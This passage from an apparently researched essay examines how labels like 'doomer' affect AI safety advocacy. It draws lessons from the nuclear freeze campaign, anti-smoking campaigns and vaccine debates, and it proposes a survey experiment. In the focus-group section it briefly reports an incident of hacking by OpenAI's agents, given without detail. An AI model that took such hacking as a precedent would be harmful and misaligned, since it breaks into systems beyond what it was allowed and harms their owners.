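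The negative tone lowered the activists' acceptability from about 52 to 47 on a 100-point scale. It had less effect on giving. People who read the negative report gave 20.2% of their earnings, compared with 22.9% for those who read the neutral one. This difference of about 0.08 standard deviations narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a loss of about five percentage points. The activists' tactics also affected acceptability more than giving, and here the gap was clearer. Readers found radical tactics 15 points less acceptable than moderate ones, but gave only about one percentage point less after reading about them, a difference that could easily be chance.

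Bechtoldt and colleagues measured real donations, so their study is better evidence about action than most studies of intentions. But the money went to a charity, not to the activists in the report. Someone who finds activists unbearable can still pay a charity to cut emissions, but joining PauseAI means associating with its activists. Labels may therefore harm recruitment more than support for the cause.

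Research on a different label also suggests that a label can lower people's opinion of a source without making them agree with it less. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy. Readers who saw the article labeled as AI-generated thought it less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but they supported the policy just as much. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages were no less persuasive when readers thought they came from an expert AI model than when readers thought they came from a human policy expert. A label that mocks the source could do more harm than "AI-generated", which is not an insult.

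### "Alarmist", and whether experts hold back

Critics of climate science have called its practitioners alarmists for decades. Calling someone an alarmist, unlike calling them an environmentalist, accuses them of exaggerating. Hoffman (2021), in *New Report Reveals Media’s Climate Alarmism Irks Readers*, shows how freely people use the word. Hoffman told readers that Feldman and Hart had found that alarmist phrasing makes people less engaged in environmental advocacy, but then quoted the sentence in which they report no effect on engagement. Feldman and Hart did find that the word "emergency" slightly reduces the credibility of news, which would have supported a milder version of Hoffman's complaint.

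Researchers can check the accusation of exaggeration by comparing old predictions with what happened. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues did this in a 2013 paper, *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* They found that climate scientists, particularly in IPCC reports, had underestimated some important changes and overestimated others less often. They concluded that scientists lean towards the less alarming estimate.

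Brysse and colleagues attribute scientists' cautious predictions mainly to the norms of science itself. Scientists value restraint and moderation, and they distrust dramatic claims whether or not a politician is likely to attack them. The paper is often read as a warning about the fear of a label, which could also make scientists cautious. Predicting too little harm is an ordinary mistake, but predicting too much confirms what opponents have been saying about the whole field.

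Some underestimates came from the limits of climate models rather than from fear of criticism. The IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists couldn't yet model them well enough to give a figure. The projections would therefore be too low if the ice sped up. The record of predictions shows that climate scientists were cautious, but we can't tell from it how much of that caution came from being called alarmists.

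AI researchers might hold back for the same reasons, and the label "doomer" gives them another. The guests at Soares's dinner who talked about nuclear material instead of extinction were holding back, though perhaps to persuade an official rather than to protect their reputations. Researchers also have a reason to exaggerate, since a frightening estimate gets them more interviews than a reassuring one. Someone could test which pressure is stronger by asking a group of AI researchers to estimate the risk, half of them anonymously and half knowing that their names would be published. Higher anonymous estimates would mean that researchers understate the risk in public, while lower ones would mean they overstate it, which would give some support to Huang's criticism of the doomers.

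### Taking over an insult

Some advocates respond to the label "doomer" by adopting it. *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (Galinsky and colleagues, 2013) reports ten experiments on what happens when people call themselves by a slur against their own group.

In one experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, volunteers thought of an insulting name for a group they belonged to. Half then recalled a time when the group had power, and half a time when it had none. Those who recalled power said they were much more willing to use the name for themselves. Another experiment found that the group's power mattered, not the individual's.

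In the later experiments, people who used the insult for themselves felt more powerful, observers saw them and their group as more powerful, and the insult became less hurtful. Neutral labels such as "woman" had none of these effects.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants "doomer" to hurt less. But although seeming more powerful helps a group that people look down on, it may not help AI safety advocates, because their opponents already describe them as a rich network trying to capture the government.

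"Doomer" also differs from the insults in these experiments because it implies a forecast. Gay activists changed the connotations of "queer", which involved no prediction that people could dispute. A researcher who says "I'm a doomer" may remove the contempt from the word, but listeners will still think the researcher expects doom, which is misleading if the researcher puts the probability at 5%. Galinsky and colleagues also did not test whether reclaiming an insult makes people more likely to believe the speaker's other claims.

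The alternative is to reject the label, as Gary Marcus does when he says he is not a doomer. *Challenge Your Stigma* (2017), a review of research on how people cope with stigma, warns that escaping a stigma can work for the individual but leave the stigma unchanged or even reinforce it. Someone who says "I'm worried about AI, but I'm not one of the doomers" implies that the doomers deserve the name. This may still be the right thing to say if the speaker disagrees with them, and it is clearer.

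### An experiment on "doomer"

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether people hear a warning from a "doomer" or an "AI safety advocate", though such an experiment would be fairly easy to run.

Every participant would read the same short statement by a fictional computer scientist. She might say, for example, that developers can't yet verify whether their most capable systems will follow instructions when nobody is watching, and that the law should require independent tests before release. Only the description of the scientist would change. One group would read no label, the second would read that she is an AI safety advocate, the third that critics call her an AI doomer, and the fourth that she calls herself one. Comparing the last two groups would show whether adopting the insult helps.

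The researchers should measure belief, liking and joining separately. For belief, participants could rate their agreement with the scientist's claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading, as in the study of AI-generated messages. For liking, they could rate how competent, honest and likeable she seems and say whether they would want to work with her. For joining, they could decide whether to give part of a cash bonus to her organisation and whether to follow a link and write to their representative. Participants should also guess how likely she thinks extinction is. If the "doomer" groups guess 90% and the others 20%, the label has changed what people think she is claiming, which is a different problem from making them distrust her.

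The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to find. For a comparison of two averages, the usual formula for the size of each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the standard test for significance, which would produce a false alarm 5% of the time if the label had no effect. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. The two numbers add up to 2.8, whose square is 7.84, and doubling that gives 15.68, the top of the fraction. To detect an effect of 0.2, each group needs 15.68 / 0.04, or about 390 people. To detect an effect half as large, 0.1, each group needs four times as many, 15.68 / 0.01, or about 1,570.

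The smaller effect is the better target, because Schuldt and colleagues found that a name had an effect of 0.14 across the whole sample, and Bechtoldt and colleagues found that hostile coverage had an effect of 0.08 on donations. Four groups of 1,570 would require 6,280 people, slightly more than in the larger of Goldwert's two experiments. Asking people for their opinions before they read would reduce the number needed to measure belief. If opinions before and after reading have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the required sample roughly in half.

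The formula also shows how large an effect had to be for the existing studies to detect it reliably. Feldman and Hart had about 780 people for each term, if the groups were equal in size, so they had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 or more but could easily have missed a smaller one. Bashir and colleagues had about 47 people for each profile of the environmental writer. An experiment with groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.58 but will usually miss one below about 0.4. When an effect that small does reach significance, the estimate will tend to be too large.

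Joining is much harder to study than belief because so few people do it. Suppose 1% of readers write to their representative when the scientist is called an AI safety advocate, and 0.8% do when she is called a doomer. Losing a fifth of its new recruits would matter to any campaign, but an experiment would need about 35,000 people in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the loss. Survey panels are too expensive at that scale. A campaign group such as ControlAI could instead run online advertisements that differ only in the label. It would need to show them to strangers, since people on its mailing list already have opinions about doomers.

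## Do warnings of catastrophe recruit people? Evidence from nuclear disarmament and AI

In the early 1980s, millions of Americans took part in the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It is probably the closest precedent for a mass movement against extinction from AI. Historians know a good deal about who joined, what opponents called them and how officials responded.

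### Why the campaign chose "freeze"

Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, had been speaking to peace groups since 1975 and thought they needed an achievable shared goal. In 1979 she suggested a nuclear freeze and a policy of nonintervention, but soon dropped the second. Several of the groups already wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. The historian Lawrence Wittner quotes her in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* telling them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

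A mutual freeze also answered an objection that had defeated earlier campaigns. Meyer explains in *How to Save the World* that officials had easily defused earlier protests by making people more afraid of the enemy's bombs than of war itself. Under Forsberg's proposal, the United States would accept limits only if the Soviet Union did too.

The idea of a nuclear freeze was easy for anyone to understand. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) contrasts it with the physics of nuclear weapons and the complexity of most arms talks, and sums it up as "We stop where we are". People could sign the same petition whether they expected the end of the world or merely thought the country had enough warheads, because "freeze" describes a remedy without predicting a war.

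According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, the freeze proposal had no authoritative, detailed statement of what it included. Forsberg's own longer version let each country replace its submarines one for one if the new ones carried only existing missiles, and it offered several ways to treat aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. Some supporters of arms control thought a freeze would take years to negotiate. Campaigners could leave these complications out of a ballot question, but members of Congress would later use them.

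### How the movement grew

Forsberg and a fellow activist drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984 in which the campaign would win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then "Middle America", and only then enter electoral politics. But activists in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot as early as November 1980, and it passed in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, which draws on records from Ronald Reagan's presidential library, it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried in the presidential election.

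The organisers worked to keep this broad appeal. They turned down East Coast peace groups' offers to host them and set up their headquarters in St Louis, in the middle of the country. Their first national coordinator, Randy Kehler, had gone to prison as a war resister, but Wittner describes him as clean-cut and anxious to keep the movement in the mainstream.

In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the nuclear freeze. In June nearly a million people rallied for it in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. The campaign's petitions gathered more than 2.3 million signatures. That autumn about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze, which won in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot.

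By then warnings of catastrophe were widespread. Publishers released more than 100 books related to nuclear fear between 1980 and 1982, most prominently Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*. During Ground Zero Week, in April 1982, people in 650 communities held talks, film screenings and candlelit vigils about the effects of nuclear war. Anyone frightened by these events could sign a freeze petition or join a local group.

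The Reagan administration may have driven more people to join the antinuclear movement than the books did. Its officials talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war, and they sought a vast increase in the defence budget while arms talks made no progress. Meyer concludes that across the whole history of antinuclear protest, changes in politics and policy explain more of the rise and fall in participation than new claims and tactics do. Movements tend to grow when experts disagree about an important policy and the losing side turns to the public for help.

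Earlier freeze proposals support Meyer's view. The United States proposed a partial freeze to the Soviet Union in 1964, and in 1970 the Senate passed a resolution calling for both countries to suspend work on strategic weapons. Neither set off a mass movement. Benford found that research on framing lacked negative cases like these, though the comparison is imperfect because nobody had taken those proposals from town to town as Kehler and his colleagues did.

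### "Freezeniks" and "foreign agents"

Opponents soon began labelling the campaigners. Jerry Falwell, a television preacher and ally of Reagan, took out newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks", "ultra libs" and "unilateral disarmers". "Freezeniks" has a Russian-sounding ending. "Unilateral disarmers" was false, since the campaign wanted both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons.

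In October 1982 Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the nuclear freeze, and in November he said that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate it. He claimed to have plenty of evidence but produced none at the time. He later cited two Reader's Digest articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that FBI and CIA officials said there was no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement. A declassified FBI report confirmed this in March 1983.

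The accusations don't seem to have reduced public support for the freeze much. In five polls taken in 1983, an average of 72% supported it and 20% opposed it, virtually the same as in six polls from 1982. A Gallup poll found that evangelical Christians, Falwell's natural audience, favoured it by more than three to one. But these polls can't show whether the accusations put people off joining the movement, because people could support a mutual freeze in a telephone survey without being publicly associated with "freezeniks".

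In private, some White House aides doubted that insults would work. In an April 1982 memo quoted by Maar, Red Cavaney advised that it might be best "not to deride" people who believed so strongly in a freeze, because their beliefs might have moral roots. Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration could co-opt the movement only by adopting "freeze language". Reagan endorsed a rival Senate resolution that used the word "freeze" but called for one only after large arms reductions. He also told protesters against nuclear war, "I'm with you".

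In November 1983 nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. White House staff didn't dispute the film's depiction of nuclear war. David Gergen, the communications director, suggested turning the discussion to how to prevent such a war and presenting Reagan's policies as the answer.

The nuclear freeze campaign's opponents mostly accepted the danger and attacked the remedy. Even *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, a hostile Heritage Foundation pamphlet, called the freeze "a false answer to the very real problems of nuclear weapons". Forsberg largely didn't have to convince people of the danger, because everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. AI safety campaigners do have to convince people, because many of their opponents deny that the danger exists.

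### The resolution of 1983

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a nuclear freeze resolution in March 1982, and members of the House of Representatives introduced an identical one. That August the House rejected a version by 204 to 202. Supporters of the freeze claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 seats in the November elections, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

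Opponents had added amendments to the resolution to complicate the simple proposal that the towns had voted for. One would end the freeze if the two countries failed to agree on reductions within a set period. Both sides claimed victory. The resolution wasn't binding, and a week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile of the kind a freeze was supposed to stop. In October the Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 votes to 40.

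The campaign responded in December by asking Congress more specifically to suspend funding for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. According to the National Academies, this left the freeze with fewer supporters in Congress, because members could no longer back it and also vote for the MX missile.

Some of those members had presumably liked the word more than the policy. Supporters of "pacing" AI development face a similar problem. Employees with very different plans signed the 2026 letter because its language was vague, and a bill with dates and limits would show how many of them agree.

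### Did the campaign change policy?

The campaign failed to win its main demand. Reagan was re-elected in 1984, his administration never negotiated a freeze with the Soviet Union, and the movement had disappeared from public view by the end of the decade.

Wittner thinks this misses most of what the movement achieved. In April 1982, about five weeks after the resolutions reached Congress, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state George Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, said he had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations into his own thinking. Large arms reductions followed, and by the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons.

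The campaign may also have had an earlier effect. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits the campaign with a congressional vote in December 1982 to hold up money for the MX, and calls this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons programme. But the hold didn't last, as the vote the following May showed.

Other people explain these events without crediting the campaign. According to ZNetwork, George Bush claimed that Reagan's military build-up had destroyed the Soviet Union, and that the Cold War would still be going on if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers". Several historians credit Reagan's personal hatred of nuclear weapons. European allies also wanted arms talks. Reagan recalled, according to the History News Network, that his first secretary of state favoured early negotiations partly because support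 for unilateral disarmament was growing in Western Europe. If so, some of the credit belongs to European protesters, whose demand was more radical than Forsberg's.

Maar finds it hard to believe that Reagan's own views were enough, since he left much of nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control. The White House memos are the best evidence for this side. They show that officials feared the movement in April 1982, the month Reagan changed his language, and that they planned to respond by talking more about peace. The campaign is much harder to connect with the treaties, which came years later and needed a Soviet leader who wanted them.

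Meyer's judgement seems about right. He thinks pressure from the movement brought Reagan back to arms control, and that this gave Gorbachev room for reforms that eventually ended the Cold War. But he calls such results "modest wins", and warns that even the most influential antinuclear movements got much less than they asked for. Wittner makes larger claims, and the Wilson Center reports that a retired American arms negotiator and a former editor of the government's diplomatic records agreed with his broad argument but disagreed with him on important points.

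### Fear, hope and duty

The framing theorists' four kinds of appeal (severity, urgency, efficacy and propriety) come from Robert Benford's study of what nuclear disarmament activists said to one another, to new recruits and to the people around them. The more activists stressed how terrible nuclear war would be and how soon it might come, the less they believed they could prevent it.

Benford and Snow write that disarmament activists overcame this problem by talking about duty. People who protest because it is right can carry on even when they seem unlikely to succeed. Benford's study was observational, so it can't show how many recruits severe warnings attracted or drove away. He also saw little of the people who heard such a warning, despaired and never came to a meeting.

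Experiments on fear are more encouraging. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants in total. Messages designed to frighten people changed their attitudes, intentions or behaviour by an average of about 0.29 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The messages worked better when they stressed how severe the danger was, and when they told people they could do something about it. The analysis found no conditions under which they backfired.

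This doesn't contradict Benford. Most participants in such experiments see one message, whereas the activists he studied talked about annihilation for years. Those activists also didn't quit, so severe warnings may have both drawn them in and discouraged them.

The bigger difficulty is that much of the research on fear concerns health. A smoker who quits reduces her own risk of cancer, so "you can do something about this" is plainly true. A person who signs a petition barely changes the chance of nuclear war or losing control of AI. For signing to seem worthwhile, she has to believe that many other people will sign and that officials will take notice. The freeze campaign could offer some evidence of this, because a town that voted for the freeze in March could point to towns that had already done so.

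People who advise peace campaigners have recommended much the same mixture for decades. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986) suggested anger, love, hope and action as ways to avoid deepening people's "psychic numbing" about the bomb. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, includes the advice to "Express Urgency with Hope". Their agreement is some evidence of what campaigners have learned, but it doesn't test whether the advice works.

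AI safety advocates make appeals of all four kinds. Soares's essay on courage is partly an appeal to duty, since he asks people who believe that AI could kill everyone to say so even if it is awkward. Advocates may need this appeal more than the freeze campaigners did, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% can offer recruits little hope but can still say that trying is the decent thing to do.

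### Disputes inside the movement

In a second field study of the disarmament movement, Benford recorded 51 disputes over framing, mostly between factions and especially between moderates and radicals. Some were about the main cause of the nuclear threat. Different peace groups blamed moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of rival states, the United States, the Soviet Union, or both.

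*The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, describes a disagreement within the freeze campaign in Austin, Texas. Some groups wanted to focus on underlying causes of the arms race, such as the power of the weapons industry, while others wanted to focus on the politicians and policies that drove it. The word "freeze" didn't commit them to either explanation, so a group that blamed capitalism and a group that blamed Reagan could still collect signatures for the same petition.

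The campaign also had to decide how much to ask for. In California, organisers drafted a ballot measure that called for a freeze and for moving money from nuclear weapons to "human needs". When polls showed it would lose, they dropped the funding demand, and the narrower measure passed with 52% of the vote. Yet the theme of the huge New York rally had been "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". A broad theme can help a rally by giving enthusiastic people from more allied groups a reason to come. Extra demands can hurt a ballot measure, which needs a majority, because each one gives some voters a reason to vote no.

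California's result was also well below the 70% or more that the freeze was getting in national polls. The state may have been less favourable to a freeze than the country as a whole, but voters there had also just heard the case against it. The actor Charlton Heston, for example, appeared in an advertisement that said the Soviet Union wouldn't honour a freeze and nobody could verify one. Polls probably overstate how well a proposal would do in a vote when few opponents have attacked it yet, as is true of most proposals about AI.

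The California campaign won the vote, but its methods recruited few people and did not build much of a movement. Harold Willens, the businessman who financed the campaign, ran it from Los Angeles, made the decisions himself and expected local activists to follow. He worried that it would otherwise become captive to "a stupid, silly fringe group". The campaign spent about $2 million on advertisements. One activist complained that it had neglected to build a local network that could produce 100 letters at short notice or send 20 people to sit in a congressman's office.

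### A real incident against a famous name

AI safety advocates first have to make a catastrophe believable. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used a dial to record their reactions to a script about AI in real time. In the first round, the script's argument for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

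For the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of the hacking by OpenAI's agents revealed in July. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round no longer seemed far-fetched, although participants still compared them to *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

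The theory of empirical credibility predicts this. It also makes sense if conservatives distrust the executives. A listener who suspects that Altman wants to boost his company can dismiss his warning for that reason, but not a break-in.

However, the groups are weak evidence of how much the incident mattered. Engagious tests messages for clients and doesn't report how many people took part or how far the dials moved. The second script also differed in other ways. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed people who thought so. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made participants more receptive to what came next. To isolate the incident's effect, the firm would have to randomly assign people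 to scripts that differ only in whether they cite the executives or the incident.

In the first round of focus groups, participants supported all six policies in the script, such as government testing and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates may therefore not need to warn of catastrophe to get people to agree with those policies. They may still need such warnings to make people care enough to act, but the focus groups didn't measure that.

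Some conservative men in the focus groups worried that if the United States regulated its own companies, nothing would restrain China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. Forsberg faced the same objection about the Soviet Union in 1979 and responded by calling for a mutual halt. Calling for a mutual halt may therefore lose fewer conservatives than demanding that American companies stop first, though the views of a few men in focus groups can't establish this.

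### An hour at Harvard

The Harvard survey of March 2026 measured belief more precisely. About 180 people came to hear Soares summarise the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, responded to arguments and questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator, for about 35, and took audience questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event.

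The change in the median, from 50% to 70%, makes the effect look larger than it was. Respondents chose among seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average estimate rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one the second time and six gave a lower one.

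Newcomers moved most, but the 60% who raised their estimates were only nine of the 15 people who said they had heard a little about the subject. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. That group is too small to show that experts were unconvinced, though the result is what one would expect if they had already heard the arguments.

The audience was unusually worried about AI even before Soares spoke. AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question in a 2023 survey. The Harvard audience answered on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers, but most of the gap must come from who attends a lecture called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% did, and the share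 who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious stake in the result, although the survey was anonymous and the paper describes its limits. People may have given higher answers out of politeness to a speaker they had just applauded. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may also have been less impressed than those who stayed to complete the second. The study had no comparison group that heard, for instance, a lecture on AI and jobs.

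Even so, at least some of the change was probably real. In Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments, even a few headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. An hour of argument could plausibly shift a willing listener's views at least as much.

### From believing to joining

The Harvard survey didn't ask whether anyone planned to join a group, give money or write to a representative. The best randomised evidence on this is discouraging for Soares. In the British trial by Social Change Lab, extinction was the harm that made people least willing to act, as the 18-message test in the United States would also suggest. Warnings of extinction can therefore increase belief but still be worse at recruiting than other messages.

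The nuclear freeze movement shows how far participation can fall short of support, even in a successful movement. The United States had roughly 170 million adults in 1982, so 72% support would mean about 120 million supporters. About one in 50 of them signed the national petition, and fewer than one in 100 went to the New York rally. Today, too, most citizens arguably view nuclear weapons negatively, but only a small minority take part in any campaign against them (Harrington, 2017).

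More fear doesn't seem to have closed this gap. Nearly half the country watched *The Day After* depict a nuclear attack in November 1983, when the campaign had organisations in two-thirds of congressional districts and was ready for recruits. If a vivid picture of catastrophe were enough to recruit people, the movement should have grown that winter, but by the following spring the freeze had lost some of its prominence. By then Reagan had promised a shield against missiles and softened his language, and the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, which made a deal with Moscow less appealing.

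Meyer suggests that people stop protesting when their government appears able to manage the problem, even if it hasn't solved it. A movement can therefore lose members after winning a few concessions. If governments start to require safety tests for AI models, many people who were frightened in 2026 may reasonably decide that governments are managing the risk, regardless of what Soares thinks of the tests.

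Advocates who want to lead with extinction have a stronger case that it persuades people than that it recruits them. People come to believe in the danger when they hear the argument at length or can connect it to something that has already happened. Far fewer will join, and the nuclear freeze campaign suggests that those who do need a demand they can repeat to a neighbour, some sign that others are joining, and a political dispute that makes the moment seem important. AI safety advocates may already have such a dispute, since by 2026 AI companies, their employees and the government were openly arguing about how fast to develop AI.

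AI safety groups have fewer local tasks to offer supporters than the nuclear freeze campaign did. More than 370 city councils endorsed the freeze, though none had authority over missiles. The resolutions had little direct effect on policy, but each gave a few residents a reason to collect signatures, speak at a meeting and find out who agreed with them. AI safety groups could ask councils to endorse an international agreement on superintelligence. They would soon learn how many of the people who tell pollsters they fear extinction are willing to spend an evening volunteering.

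## Can advocates answer hostile framing? Evidence from public health and AI

Nuclear freeze campaigners could shrug off names like "freezeniks" partly because most Americans already feared nuclear war. Anti-smoking campaigners faced an industry that denied for decades that smoking was dangerous. When the denials stopped working, cigarette companies and their allies talked about freedom instead.

### Smoking and the "nanny state"

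Iain Macleod, a British Conservative politician, popularised the phrase "nanny state" in a 1965 magazine column about a new speed limit. As health minister in 1954, he had chain-smoked while telling reporters about the link between smoking and lung cancer.

A person can believe that smoking kills and still think adults should be free to smoke. This objection was very useful to the tobacco industry because more evidence about lung cancer does not answer it. In 1978 Californians voted on Proposition 5, which would have restricted smoking in workplaces and enclosed public places. Tobacco companies spent about $6 million to defeat it, working through a group called Californians for Common Sense. The group's advertisements mostly avoided health and attacked the measure's cost and its intrusion into private life. The measure had led in early polls, but about 54% of voters rejected it.

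"Prohibitionist" was a cruder label that recalled America's failed ban on alcohol. Like "unilateral disarmers", it exaggerated what most campaigners wanted, which was smoke-free workplaces, higher taxes and limits on advertising. None of these would stop an adult from buying cigarettes. The companies also paid for allies who sounded like ordinary smokers. Philip Morris, for example, funded the National Smokers Alliance, which a public relations firm set up in 1993.

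### How campaigners replied

Campaigners answered the appeal to smokers' freedom by pointing out that non-smokers had freedoms too, which was a better reply than arguing that health matters more than freedom. The industry's own pollster, the Roper Organization, anticipated this argument. In 1978 it told the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, that what a smoker does to himself "may be his business" but that harm to non-smokers was a different matter.

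The evidence for such harm was thin at the time. In 1981 the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study of about 91,500 non-smoking Japanese wives, in which those married to heavy smokers died of lung cancer about twice as often as those married to non-smokers. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, and the Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that these cancers killed about 3,000 American non-smokers a year. Campaigners could now accept the whole libertarian argument about adult choice and still demand smoke-free offices, because the person at the next desk hadn't chosen to smoke. Flight attendants illustrated the point particularly well because they couldn't leave the cabin.

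Campaigners also talked about children, who cannot make an informed adult choice. In 1995 David Kessler, head of the Food and Drug Administration, called smoking a "pediatric disease" because most smokers start young. But the companies readily agreed that children shouldn't smoke, and in 1998 Philip Morris launched a campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke". *Getting to the Truth* (Matthew Farrelly and colleagues, 2002) found that teenagers exposed to the campaign were, if anything, more open to smoking. AI safety advocates who lead with harm to children should expect AI companies to agree too, and to offer parental controls.

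A different reply was to expose the companies' deceit. In 1990 California used money from a cigarette tax to broadcast an advertisement in which actors playing tobacco executives discussed how to replace the customers who died. Four years later, seven real executives told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and leaked documents soon showed that companies had known otherwise for decades. This gave people who hated being told what to do a reason to be angry with the industry as well as the government.

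*Evaluation of Antismoking Advertising Campaigns* (Goldman and Glantz, 1998) reviewed 186 focus groups with more than 1,500 children and adults. Advertisements about industry manipulation and second-hand smoke were the most effective. Those about long-term health effects, the most obvious reason not to smoke, were among the ineffective ones. This suggests that the worst consequence of a problem may not be the best message for advocates to use.

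Focus groups show what people like, but there is also some evidence about behaviour. *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence* (Farrelly and colleagues, 2005) studied "truth", a national campaign about industry deceit. Smoking among American students fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002. The researchers compared places where the advertisements ran more and less often, and attributed about 22% of the fall, or roughly 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. That represents many teenagers, but most of the decline had other causes, and cigarettes were also getting more expensive.

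### "Anti-vaxxer" and "vaccine hesitant"

In arguments about vaccines, people on the side of public health apply the hostile label. "Anti-vaxxer" is about as ambiguous as "doomer". Merriam-Webster's definition covers opposition to vaccines or to laws that require them, so the label can apply to both a vaccinated person who opposes mandates and someone who thinks vaccines cause autism.

Many health officials prefer the term "vaccine hesitant", which is politer and implies that the person might still change their mind. The term is also a little misleading. An expert group that advised the World Health Organization defined vaccine hesitancy as delaying or refusing available vaccines, which includes people who have firmly decided to refuse.

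It is hard to establish whether the harsher label makes the people it names more entrenched, but some people have adopted it. In *Identifying the Prevalence, Correlates, and Policy Consequences of Anti-Vaccine Social Identity*, Motta and colleagues (2021) found that 22% of Americans identified as anti-vaxxers, 8% always and 14% sometimes. In *The Association Between Vaccination Status Identification and Societal Polarization*, Henkel and colleagues (2023) followed 3,267 vaccinated and 2,038 unvaccinated people in Germany and Austria. Unvaccinated people who identified more strongly with their status reacted more strongly against compulsory vaccination and were more likely to act on their plans to resist it.

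Neither study can show that an insult produced the identity. A person may resist vaccination because they see themselves as an anti-vaxxer, or start to see themselves that way after years of resisting. But the hostility they perceive is real. *Discriminatory Attitudes Against Unvaccinated People During the Pandemic* (Bor et al., 2023) found that vaccinated people in 21 countries disliked the unvaccinated as much as people commonly dislike immigrants and minorities. The unvaccinated mostly did not dislike vaccinated people in return.

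Respectful conversation seems to help. In Quebec, Arnaud Gagneur and colleagues (2018) had counsellors talk to new mothers on a maternity ward, asking about their worries before offering information. At seven months, vaccination coverage among their babies was about seven percentage points higher than among babies whose mothers had no session. This study didn't test the label "anti-vaxxer" either, but opening with it would presumably have made mothers less willing to talk.

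AI safety advocates who call their opponents "AI risk deniers" take the same risk as doctors who say "anti-vaxxer", and the risk is greatest with people who are unsure. The German and Austrian results are also consistent with the objection that "doomer" turns a belief about AI into an identity.

### What happens when people hear both sides

Most framing studies give people one message, but in politics people usually hear an opposing one as well. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how the order and timing of opposing messages matter. They ran two experiments, one on the Patriot Act, an American counterterrorism law, and one on a proposal to limit urban growth. When people read opposing arguments at the same time, the effects roughly cancelled out. When days or weeks passed between the arguments, most people gave more weight to the last one, because the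 effect of the earlier one had faded.

The researchers asked some participants to consider, as they read each statement, whether it made them more or less favourable to the policy. These participants formed firmer opinions and gave more weight to what they had read first. In *Counterframing Effects* (2013), Chong and Druckman argued that repetition can also strengthen an opinion enough for people to reject a later reply. Advocates can therefore sometimes wait to answer an attack that opponents make once, since it will fade, but if opponents repeat it every day, waiting makes people more likely to reject the answer.

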